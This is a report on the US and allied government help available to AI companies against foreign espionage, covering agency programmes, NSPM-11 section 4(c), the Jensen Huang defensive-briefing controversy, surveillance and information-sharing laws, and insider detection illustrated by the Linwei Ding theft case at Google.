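CISA has long offered free services to private operators of critical infrastructure. It scans their internet-facing systems for known flaws and sends regular reports. Its regional advisers can visit a site to assess its physical security or cyber defences, and it supplies ready-made scenarios for rehearsing the response to an attack. A company enrols by email or through CISA's regional office and doesn't need a contract or a clearance.

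The catch is that an AI company may not count as "critical infrastructure". The government's established list of 16 sectors includes information technology and communications but not AI. A large AI developer with its own data centres has a good case that it belongs to the information technology sector. A small startup that rents all its computers has a weaker case, but it loses nothing by asking.

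CISA defends networks, so it is not the agency to call about a suspicious employee. It had nearly 1,000 fewer workers than in January 2025, according to figures given at a congressional hearing on 19 November 2026 and reported in MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026). The White House said a few days later that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical jobs and expected to hire over 400 more. The agency has also gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed head.

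AI companies may have another reason to doubt that they are a priority for CISA. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI security that is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was nevertheless "nowhere to be seen" in it. The administration says that it wants CISA to concentrate on federal networks and critical infrastructure. Gold Eagle, a government programme from July 2026 to find security flaws in critical infrastructure, aims partly to give private firms more access to advanced models. AI developers are presumably there to supply tools that protect other companies, not to receive protection themselves.

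### The National Counterintelligence and Security Center

This centre publishes short, unclassified warnings about foreign intelligence methods but does not investigate cases. One warning, for example, covers investors who use a funding round to get at a startup's technology. The centre also works with the FBI on guidance for insider threat programmes, and uncleared companies can use that guidance too. In 2021 it announced outreach to five emerging technology sectors, including AI. Companies and trade associations could ask it for briefings.

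The ODNI was considering cuts in 2025, so it is harder to know how much of this help a company can get now. An AI company might reasonably use the published material and ask the FBI for the briefing. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) can also be confused with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has the same initials but does a different job.

| Agency or programme | What it offers | Who can ask | How to ask | What it will not do |
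|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI field office | Briefings, a named contact, investigation of suspected spying | Any company | Call the private sector coordinator | Guard networks, screen applicants, or promise to share what it finds |
| InfraGard and the Domestic Security Alliance Council | Unclassified reports, contact with the FBI and with other firms | US citizens working in critical infrastructure; large companies | Apply for membership | Keep discussions secret from a wide membership |
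| NSA contractor services | DNS filter, scans of exposed systems, threat intelligence, penetration tests | Companies with a defence contract or non-public defence information | Email or web form | Detect insiders, or serve firms with no defence tie |
| NSA AI Security Center | Published guidance; other help by agreement | Anyone for guidance; otherwise mainly those working on national security systems | Approach the centre directly | Guarantee a particular service |
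| CISA | Scans, site assessments, exercise material | Mainly critical infrastructure operators | Regional office or email | Investigate spies |
| National Counterintelligence and Security Center | Published warnings, guidance on insider threats, some briefings | Anyone for publications | Contact the centre or go through a trade association | Investigate cases or protect networks |

### Section 4(c) of NSPM-11

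A company that builds one of the most capable models but has no defence contract can therefore get briefings and general advice, but not the NSA's contractor services. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) could change that. Under it, the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA (acting through the AI Security Center) have 120 days to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" that help to secure the country's most advanced AI.

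The word "willing" makes this voluntary for companies, but the section has no test for which willing companies an agency must accept. The phrase "most cutting-edge AI technologies" suggests a handful of leading labs. It could also include chip designers or cloud providers, since partners only have to be private companies. A startup with a good specialised model might be left out.

The officials "shall" develop partnerships, but the kinds of help come after the word "may". The list has six items:

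- sharing threat intelligence
- joint AI red-team exercises, in which specialists play the attacker to find weaknesses
- help with vetting personnel
- joint security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners"

An agency could arguably comply by sending a few labs an occasional threat bulletin and doing none of the rest.

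The last item could be the biggest change, because the support already exists. If the NSA opened its contractor services to AI companies without defence contracts, a lab could have them in weeks. But the NSA might need further legal authority first. It says its one-to-one information sharing with companies is based on a section of the 2019 defence authorisation act and a 2020 delegation of powers that concerns the defence industrial base. The memorandum does not supply the further authority, because a president's memorandum cannot override a statute and this one applies only "consistent with applicable law".

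Help with vetting would address the biggest weakness in the older system, which leaves most AI researchers unvetted. But "assisting" could mean anything from advice on interview questions to a check of names against intelligence files, and the second would raise much harder legal problems. "Red-teaming" is ambiguous too, because AI companies often use the term for attempts to make a model misbehave, while a company worried about spies would want the NSA to try to steal the weights. A company should specify which kind of red-teaming it is asking for.

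The item on data centres could matter a great deal to firms that rent their computing power, because they have little control over the building. For these firms, the agency would also need the landlord or cloud provider to agree.

Section 4(c) names only one threat, "malicious distillation attacks". It doesn't mention foreign recruitment of employees, although the item on vetting implies it. It also doesn't mention the FBI, which is odd because the FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States and already has field offices. The FBI director and the Secretary of Homeland Security, who is responsible for CISA, are among the memorandum's addressees, but the section gives neither a role. It directs agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable", but a company would still be wise to have one person handle all its contacts with them.

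Two general provisions at the end of the memorandum weaken section 4(c) further. One makes everything subject to the availability of appropriations, and that section comes with no money of its own. Under the other, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Most presidential directives have similar wording, so it isn't a sign of bad faith, but a company that the NSA turns down cannot sue. The memorandum is firmer with companies elsewhere, and orders agencies to end contracts with those that repeatedly act against its policies.

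### What the government has set up since

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026, and no public announcement of a partnership under section 4(c) had come to light by early December. IANS mentions the order to build partnerships in its account of the New York Times investigation but does not report that any agency has built one. A White House official told the newspaper that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology, which is too general to show whether those actions included any partnerships.

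This doesn't prove the agencies missed the deadline. Both sides have reasons to keep such an arrangement quiet, since a foreign service would like to know which labs the NSA is helping and how. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by early September, which may cover some of this. But a company that hasn't heard from an agency can't assume there is a programme for it to join.

Little of the visible activity since June has involved partnerships under section 4(c). *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in September the NSA, FBI and CISA jointly warned about distillation. The warning is useful, but it is not a partnership, and nothing shows that it came out of section 4(c). The Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to make recommendations, until about the start of February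 2027. Its work includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches. Clayton is also one of the four officials responsible under section 4(c), so the force may decide what the partnerships look like.

AI companies and the NSA are in contact. In early December the agency urged the operators of national security systems to strengthen their encryption because of discoveries by AI companies, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The companies were helping the government in that case, so it would be a good time for one of them to ask for something in return.

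The memorandum has no application procedure, so a company that wants to use section 4(c) should write to the AI Security Center, the channel it names. Specific requests are better than a general proposal for partnership. For example, a lab without a defence contract could ask for the NSA's contractor services on the network that holds its weights, and for an exercise in which NSA staff try to reach them. If the NSA refuses, the lab will at least learn whether the obstacle is law, money or lack of interest. The lab should also send a copy of its request to the FBI field office, because section 4(c) doesn't involve the FBI automatically.

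### The voluntary testing scheme

An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a separate scheme that companies sometimes confuse with security help. Under the scheme, the government asks AI developers to let it test their advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*. The NSA has a key role in the testing, but DiMolfetta (2026) reported that August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies take part.

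*What Trump’s Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean* (DeCesare, 2026) reports that the order also calls for closer collaboration between the government and AI developers. But the tests examine what a model can do, not whether a foreign service is inside the company's network. They may even add a little risk, because people outside the company get access to an unreleased model. The benefit for counterintelligence is indirect. A company that takes part will get to know people at the NSA, and could ask them for threat intelligence or for help under section 4(c). Before handing anything over, the company should ask how the government will protect the model.

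### A London office

Several leading American AI companies have research offices in London. Two British agencies can help them, and most of that help requires neither a clearance nor a government contract.

The National Protective Security Authority is part of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. It advises on physical and personnel security, including how to screen staff and spot insider threats. Most of its guidance is free online. Its Think Before You Link campaign, which includes an app, teaches people to recognise fake profiles on professional networking sites. In October 2023 MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online.

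The authority's specialists give direct advice mainly to operators of national infrastructure. Britain added data centres to that category in September 2024, so the company that owns the data centre where a lab trains its models may get more direct advice than the lab does. The authority won't vet staff for private firms.

The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Its Early Warning service is free to British organisations. A company registers its internet addresses and domain names, and the centre alerts it if they match information about attacks, some of which is not public. The service is simpler and more limited than the NSA's, but it doesn't require a defence contract. An American lab's London office could therefore get government threat alerts while its San Francisco headquarters doesn't qualify for the NSA's. The registration would presumably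 cover only the British part of its network.

The centre also has a free tool for practising how to respond to a cyber attack. It takes reports of incidents but reserves hands-on help for the most serious ones. Some government contracts require Cyber Essentials, its paid certificate of basic security, but the protections the certificate covers are too basic to stop a foreign intelligence service.

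Britain's National Security Act 2023 made it an offence to obtain a trade secret for a foreign power, which could cover the theft of model weights from a London server. The police would lead the investigation with MI5's support, and the company would probably have to deal with the FBI at the same time, so a London office should know whom to call in both countries.

The two countries also share the Secure Innovation advice with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, their partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The heads of the five domestic security agencies launched its principles together in California in October 2023, and the countries published fuller guidance a year later. The five principles are that a company should know the threats it faces, and then secure its business environment, products, partnerships and growth.

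AI companies are most likely to neglect the advice on growth. A lab that doubles its staff in a year and opens an office abroad gives new people access faster than it can learn much about them, and each funding round may bring in an investor with ties to a foreign state. The guidance covers checking investors and partners and protecting devices during travel, and there is also a version for investors. It is aimed at young technology companies, so it is probably the best place to begin for a startup of 30 people with no security staff, but a lab with thousands of employees will need to go well beyond it.

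## Receiving warnings drawn from secret intelligence

A threat bulletin describes methods that a foreign intelligence service might use on anyone, but a warning that a service has targeted a particular company, or someone in it, usually depends on a secret source, such as an informant or an intercepted message. The agency that has the source will be wary of losing it.

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a Chinese intelligence officer boasts of a new contact on the data storage team at an American AI lab. The lab's head of security would want to know at once. But if the lab suddenly suspends three storage engineers, the officer may guess that somebody is reading his messages, and the NSA could lose a source that was useful for much more than protecting this lab.

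### From an intercept to a company

NSA analysts would put the intercepted message in a classified report. A reader needs a clearance at the right level, a need to know, and separate approval for intercepted communications. The lab's head of security may hold a Secret clearance for the company's military work and still not qualify. The agency that collected the intelligence tends to keep control of it, so the FBI would normally have to ask the NSA before passing anything to the lab.

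The common solution is a "tearline", a second version of the report that leaves out the source and has a lower classification or none. The name comes from paper reports, where an official could tear off the bottom of the page and hand it over. In this case the analysts might write only that a foreign intelligence service is interested in the lab's storage engineers. The lab could then check who has been copying files, but it couldn't tell whether an engineer had agreed to spy or had only chatted to a stranger at a conference.

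Agencies can occasionally give an executive temporary access to particular secret material, sometimes for a single meeting, after a quick check and a signed non-disclosure agreement. In 2013 the FBI did this for scores of bank executives and security officers to brief them on a wave of cyber attacks against their banks. The executive can't repeat any of the material to staff, who then get odd instructions without a reason, so it is worth asking before the meeting ends for a sentence or two that the security team may see.

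Warnings to hacking victims are more routine. FBI agents may find a company's files on a server they have seized, or learn from intelligence that its machines are communicating with hackers. They can often pass on a date and an internet address without revealing how they got them. The warning still has to reach the right person. In September 2015 an FBI agent called the Democratic National Committee to say that Russian hackers were in its network. The switchboard put him through to the help desk, where a technician wasn't sure the caller was genuine, and the hackers stayed for months. An AI company can avoid this by giving its FBI field office a named contact, who should check any such call by calling the office back on its published number.

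In a defensive briefing, officials warn a particular person or company that a foreign service is targeting them, and sometimes name the suspected agent. Any company can request a more general talk on spies' methods. Around 2015, FBI agents gave a defensive briefing to Representative Eric Swalwell about Christine Fang, a Chinese woman who had helped to raise money for him and whom they suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. He broke off contact. Fang left the United States abruptly in mid-2015, while the FBI was still investigating her. Nobody has shown that the briefing caused her to leave, but the risk of losing a suspect this way makes agents hesitate to give such warnings.

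### Who decides

Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, requires American intelligence agencies to warn the intended victim when they have credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. Senior officials can waive this duty to warn on certain grounds, for example if a warning would unduly endanger an intelligence source. The directive would cover a foreign service's plan to kidnap an AI researcher abroad, but not a plan to recruit her.

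No comparable rule obliges agencies to warn companies about spying. The FBI generally notifies victims of hacks, though it may wait if early notice would spoil an investigation. Defensive briefings depend even more on officials' judgement. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on the FBI's decision in 2016 not to give Donald Trump's campaign a defensive briefing about Russia. The FBI's head of counterintelligence had feared that a briefing would alert anyone in the campaign who was working with the Russians. The inspector general found no Justice Department or FBI policy that governed the decision.

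The agency that owns the intelligence can object to its use, but the president has final authority over classified information and can overrule everyone involved. A case involving a famous executive is therefore likely to go to officials well above the field office.

### The Nvidia case

NVIDIA designs the chips that most large AI models run on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, speaks to the president regularly. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, an October 2026 New York Times investigation by Swan, Haberman and colleagues, reported that US agencies had been watching Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen who was close to him. She was a leading executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought NVIDIA chips for data centres in South-East Asia and rented out the computing power, including to Chinese firms. People briefed on the surveillance said officials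 had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. The officials had told President Trump about a year earlier, and he chose not to act. Nobody had given Jensen Huang a defensive briefing.

Jensen Huang has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang. He and an NVIDIA spokesman say he never received a defensive briefing about her, according to Hindustan Times' *How Jensen Huang’s Affair Spiraled Into a National Security Nightmare*. The Justice and Commerce departments have confirmed that in 2024 investigators began looking into possible export violations involving Megaspeed, as IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Says He Never Received a 'Defensive Intelligence Briefing'* reports. Megaspeed denies any violation and says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

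The claim that she worked for Chinese intelligence is still an allegation. It rests on classified material, and Jensen Huang says he doesn't believe the claim. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of "groundless smears and slanders". Singapore barred her from returning after a police inquiry into inaccurate declarations, but its home ministry said it had not investigated her for espionage.

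Officials have also given different accounts of what the intelligence means. In *China’s top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, Barnes, Mickle and colleagues describe a memo that circulated among top policymakers in spring 2026. According to people briefed on the intelligence, China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang to collect information on Jensen Huang, and perhaps to influence NVIDIA to push for sales of its best chips to China.

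Senior analysts from across the intelligence agencies were more cautious when they briefed congressional staff on 24 November. CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO* reports that they said she had been in contact with a ministry officer since at least spring 2025. They had no indication that the ministry had specifically tasked her with collecting intelligence on Jensen Huang or that she had passed on anything of significant value. The ministry may also have been watching her. Both accounts describe contact with Chinese intelligence but differ on its purpose.

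The White House took the most relaxed view. Trump wrote that the government had no reason to believe Jensen Huang's return to NVIDIA posed any risk to national security. NVIDIA's board had accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November and reinstated him on 22 November, after Trump intervened.

Marco Rubio, who is both Secretary of State and national security adviser, had the memo drafted. CBS News reported that its recipients included the vice president, the Commerce Secretary and the CIA director. CBS's list, which may be incomplete, doesn't include the director of the FBI, the agency that would normally give a defensive briefing to someone in the United States. The FBI was already investigating the Megaspeed export case, so its agents had to consider a possible prosecution as well as a possible spy.

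### Why nobody warned him

No official has explained the silence on the record. One possible reason is that a warning to Jensen Huang could have alerted Alice Huang to the surveillance, although Swan and colleagues say it is unclear whether this played any part. They add that officials at first believed he knew nothing of her alleged role, while some senior people in the administration doubted that he could have remained unaware. Such doubts would be another reason to keep quiet, as they were for the FBI in 2016, but nobody has said they were decisive here.

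Trade policy is another possible reason. Trump was reportedly wary of disrupting NVIDIA's chip sales, which support the stock market, and of complicating trade relations with China. The National Herald opinion piece *The Jensen Huang file* points out that Washington was reopening the chip trade with China while the memo circulated. Personal trust may also have mattered. Trump called Jensen Huang "an honorable guy" and said he believed Huang had no idea. He also says he doesn't remember the warning. In The Contrarian's *The Huang Affair and Trump’s Indefatigable Disregard for U.S. Intelligence Agencies*, retired CIA executive Brian O'Neill accepts that agencies may delay a warning to protect an operation, but he doesn't accept a delay because somebody trusts the person being targeted.

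Protecting surveillance is a legitimate reason to withhold a warning, but it did not rule out every warning. The export investigation was under way and the press had written about Megaspeed in 2025, so an agent could have advised Jensen Huang to keep his distance from the company's executives without mentioning intercepts. He might still have made Alice Huang suspicious by treating her differently, but he could have cited the press coverage as his reason.

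### What Jensen Huang told Congress

On 1 December, Jensen Huang gave a closed-door interview to two House committees. In his opening statement, he denied giving Alice Huang confidential or sensitive information (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*). According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he could not say how many chips NVIDIA had sold to Megaspeed or what checks NVIDIA had made on her. The committee's document is the Republican majority's account, and the transcript may give a fuller picture.

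On 3 December, Jensen Huang testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee. IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang Says US Never Briefed Him on Alleged Chinese Spy* reports that Senator Jack Reed suggested Trump should have warned Jensen Huang about Alice Huang, whether or not she proved to be an intelligence asset. Jensen Huang replied that he didn't know, and said the president had never raised the subject before it became public.

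He also said the relationship had raised "no red flags", and admitted that he hadn't told his board about it. Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) gives his account of several things that could have worried him. NVIDIA got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to look in all the boxes of chips, and stopped selling to the company. Singapore detained Alice Huang, who contacted him for information. At one point she asked him for a job with NVIDIA in China. NVIDIA banned Megaspeed in June 2025, and by his account the relationship lasted until around the end of that year or early 2026.

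According to Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who heard the testimony, NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, had told the House committees a day earlier that while Jensen Huang was travelling to China with Trump, she asked to handle government relations there (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). If Meeks's recollection is right, the two were still in touch after the affair had ended. The House Intelligence Committee has asked Huang to appear at a classified hearing on 9 December.

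### What silence is worth

When the story broke, an NVIDIA spokesman said the company was confident that if the government believed anyone was a threat to American industry, "it would let us know". If the reporting is right, officials had believed this about Alice Huang for around a year without telling anyone at NVIDIA. The company was wrong to treat silence as reassurance, and a startup without White House connections has even less reason to do so.

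Hearing no warning is probably only very weak evidence that a company's people are not being targeted. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that a foreign service is seriously targeting a given executive. The agencies notice 30% of such operations and warn the target in half of the cases they notice. An executive who is a target then has an 85% chance of hearing nothing, and hearing nothing lowers the chance that he is a target from 10% to about 8.6%. Silence would be strong evidence of safety only if the agencies noticed most operations and nearly always warned the target.

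The agencies may also be detecting fewer threats. O'Neill writes that counterintelligence squads in many FBI field offices have only 50 to 60% of their authorised staff, because experienced investigators have moved to immigration and violent crime cases. A former intelligence official gives the same range in The Asian Age's *Why FBI, CIA Missed Jensen Huang’s Suspected Spy Links*, but cites contacts and news reports, so the two figures may not be independent.

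### NVIDIA's new security posts

On 30 November NVIDIA announced a new chief compliance officer, a chief security officer who reports directly to the chief executive, and a vice president of global intelligence and national security. The vice president will lead a team of former government staff who will deal with the intelligence agencies and assess the national security risks of products, services and customers, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*. This is a sensible reform for a company that had relied on the government to contact it. People who know the agencies can at least ask them about a customer, and will probably recognise that a vague tearline is a warning drawn from secret intelligence.

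All three report to Jensen Huang, which is a weakness. The compliance officer also reports to the board, but NVIDIA dropped an earlier plan for that person to answer to a board committee, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* reports. If these posts had existed in 2025 and an agent had wanted to warn the company about its chief executive's companion, the obvious contact would have worked for the chief executive. NVIDIA's board now has a committee on national security and export controls, which would be a better place to take such a warning. Any AI company could name a director or its general counsel to receive warnings about its leaders, and tell its FBI field office who that is.

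### Section 702

Two US laws affect how many warnings there are to pass on, and both are in trouble. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target, and compel American communications companies to help. The intercepted message about the lab's storage team could easily come from it. By the government's count, over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on material gathered under the section, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

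Congress let the section lapse at the end of 12 June 2026. A long dispute over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the data for Americans' communications had already delayed renewal. Democrats then refused to extend it while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was Trump's choice for acting Director of National Intelligence. Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) describes Pulte as having no known national security experience.

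Collection has continued anyway, because in March a court approved it for a year and that approval outlasts the law. Communications companies that refuse to comply risk a fine of $250,000 a day. In November Jay Clayton, who now holds the intelligence post, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

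The court's approval runs out on 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want a renewal before the new Congress meets in January, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics won't accept one without major reforms. Without a new law by the March deadline, agencies could still intercept messages overseas, and the FBI could still get individual court orders to watch suspected spies inside the United States. But they would probably learn less about foreign officers who use American email and messaging services, and so would have fewer warnings to give.

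### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which is separate from the agency CISA, protects companies that share technical signs of a cyber attack, such as a malicious file or the address of a hacker's server, with the government or one another. The protections include immunity from some lawsuits, an antitrust exemption and confidential treatment of business information (Brown, 2026, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). When one victim shares such signs, the FBI and CISA can warn others before the same hackers reach them.

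The law is in force only through 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, and temporary government funding runs out the same day. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the law to 2035, but that bill could fail because of disputes over the Iran war and total spending. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that negotiators are considering attaching it to the next funding measure. Another short extension looks more likely than a long one.

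The law has lapsed twice, during the autumn 2025 shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Information a company shared before a lapse keeps its protection. Congress made the February renewal retroactive, but companies can't count on it doing so again. So from 12 December, an AI company should check that the law is still in force before it sends attack data to the government or a rival lab.

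A lapse would matter much less for warnings about people. The law covers technical threats, so it would have made no difference to a warning about Alice Huang.

### Canada's 2024 law

Until 2024, Canadian law let the Canadian Security Intelligence Service share most of its intelligence only within government, so companies usually got unclassified briefings about threats in general. The Countering Foreign Interference Act, which became law in June 2024, lets the service disclose information to any person or organisation to help them resist threats to Canada's security.

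Before the service can share information with a company, it must have given that information to the federal department it concerns. It must also leave out personal information about Canadians and other people in Canada, apart from the recipient, and the names of other Canadian organisations. An AI lab in Toronto could therefore learn that a named officer in Beijing was asking about its engineers, but probably not the name of the local consultant who was helping him. The law allows the service to share information but doesn't require it to, so a Canadian company can't treat silence as reassurance either.

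Copying this law would probably not have changed the outcome for Jensen Huang. The FBI already had the power to warn him, and Alice Huang was a foreigner abroad, so even the Canadian rules would have let officials name her.

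## Vetting employees and detecting insiders

Security agencies seldom warn a company about a particular person, so a company has to find most insiders (employees or contractors who misuse legitimate access) itself. It can watch its own buildings and computers far more closely than the FBI can, but it can't search someone's home, read intelligence files or look up flight bookings. Google needed help with some of these tasks in the case of Linwei (Leon) Ding, which is probably the best-documented theft of AI secrets so far.

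### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding moved from China to the United States in 2010, worked for two American chip-design firms and joined Google in 2019. He developed software that makes thousands of AI chips work together as one supercomputer, so his job entitled him to read confidential documents about the chips and the data centres. In August 2020, according to The Wire China, he began exchanging messages with a recruiter in China on WeChat. The recruiter introduced him to several firms without success, and then in April 2022 to Rongshu, a Beijing startup that wanted a chief technology officer.

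Ding first uploaded Google's secrets to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022, the month he first spoke to Rongshu's chairman. He copied text and screenshots from internal pages into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. A member of Google's security team testified that the copying removed details its monitoring software looked for, such as a document's author or original folder. By spring 2023 he had moved 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors counted 105 trade secrets among them, covering the design of Google's chips, the machines that hold them and the software that runs them.

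Rongshu offered Ding the job in June 2022. He then spent nearly five months in China and met investors there, but never told Google about the job, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). In 2023 he left Rongshu, founded his own company, Zhisuan, and joined a Chinese startup programme called MiraclePlus. He listed as a reference a Google vice president he had never met, with an email address that prosecutors said Ding had created. That November, he told investors from a stage in Beijing that fewer than ten people in the world could build such a supercomputer and that he was one of them. One of his slides proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's system.

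Google came close to catching Ding in early December 2023, when its monitoring software detected that he had uploaded another 66 files while in China. On 8 December an investigator questioned him by video at 1 a.m. Beijing time, and noticed that the room was very dark and Ding looked dishevelled. Ding said he wasn't looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any Google documents in his possession. The investigator closed the case without discovering the earlier uploads.

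On the day of that call, Ding had his intern scan his badge at his office in California so that he would seem to be at work. According to prosecutors, Google's systems compared badge records with the location of network logins and produced an "Impossible Location Signal" if the two didn't match. But The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch.

Ding resigned on 26 December, with a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. Two or three days later, an outsider who has never been publicly identified told Google about the presentation in Beijing, and Google suspended his access within about an hour. The next morning he got into the campus with a guest badge and deleted thousands of files from his laptop before Google locked it. Investigators then searched the logs and found the first uploads, which were by then more than 19 months old.

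Google collected Ding's laptop on 4 January 2024 and referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents discovered his flight to China, rushed to get a search warrant and broke down his door early on 6 January. If Google had called the FBI two days later, Ding would probably have been in China. A week after the search, with a second warrant, agents found more than 1,000 confidential files in his personal account. They had questioned him for three hours without reading him his rights, and a judge later barred his statements from the trial, according to MLex's *Judge suppresses statements made to FBI during interrogation of ex-Google engineer* (2025).

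### The verdict and the sentence

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets. They said that much of the technology was already in Google's published patents and that one item marked "Confidential" was a cartoon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In January 2026, the jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described this as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

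On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of former Google engineer Ding's economic espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit, and Chhabria found too little evidence of this for the period when Ding took the files. He wrote that, at most, Ding had later formed a plan "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). The theft convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

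The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports, and Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked firms. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

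Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the secrets to anybody, so he may not have been a spy. This matters a great deal in court but less to a security team, which would have seen the same uploads and false badge records if a Chinese intelligence officer had been directing him. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, and Ding's sentence suggests that a company shouldn't rely much on deterrence.

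### What a company can do by itself

A background check before hiring can confirm someone's identity, degrees and past jobs, and may turn up a criminal record. It is worth doing, partly because fake or planted applicants are a risk and DCSA found that résumés were the most common method of approach to cleared companies. But a check in 2019 would probably have found nothing wrong with Ding, because his career was genuine and his first known contact with the recruiter came 15 months after he started. Later checks could have found more, since Zhisuan was a registered company by October 2023 and MiraclePlus published Ding's biography that November.

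The next step is to limit access. Google already restricted the stolen information to staff whose work related to it, and Ding was one of them. A company can also limit how much each person can take. An engineer may need to read hundreds of design documents in a year, but hardly anyone needs to export 129 of them in a day to an account the company doesn't control.

A two-person rule requires a second authorised person to approve a sensitive action. The armed forces use such rules for nuclear weapons, and Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to its model weights. The rule suits weights because they are very large files that few people need to copy. It would be impractical for design documents, which hundreds of engineers open every day. The rule also fails if people approve requests as a courtesy. Ding's intern testified that she didn't know why he was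 away when she swiped his badge, and that it was not uncommon for Google staff to swipe badges for each other after the company began to require office attendance.

Monitoring is the control that could most plausibly have caught Ding earlier. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's insider threat work was "horrific". That seems harsh about the uploads, which Ding disguised, but fair about December 2023. By then Google had records of a suspicious upload by Ding, his logins from China and his badge being used in California, but nobody connected them. One remedy is to give a single team all three kinds of record. Another is to require a search of a person's whole history after a first suspicious upload, which is how Google eventually found the rest of Ding's uploads.

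Travel and contact rules cover employees' conduct off the premises. Google told staff to report remote work from abroad and automatically limited network access from countries such as China, Iran and North Korea. Its employment agreement also barred outside work that competed with its business. A dishonest employee can ignore such rules, as Ding did, but breaking a clear rule gives the company grounds to act before it can prove theft. A sensible contact rule would ask staff to report anyone who offers them a paid side role or money for information about their work, but not ordinary contact with family and friends. The rule should also not discourage whistleblowing. US law protects employees who report suspected crimes to the authorities in confidence, even if the report contains trade secrets.

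### Training for approaches outside work

OpenAI's training has included a scenario in which a spy befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground, bringing a child each time, and asks about the employee's work, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The report also describes warnings about people who offer money, listen in cafés or try to seduce staff. OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaning or kitchen staff are working for someone else. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

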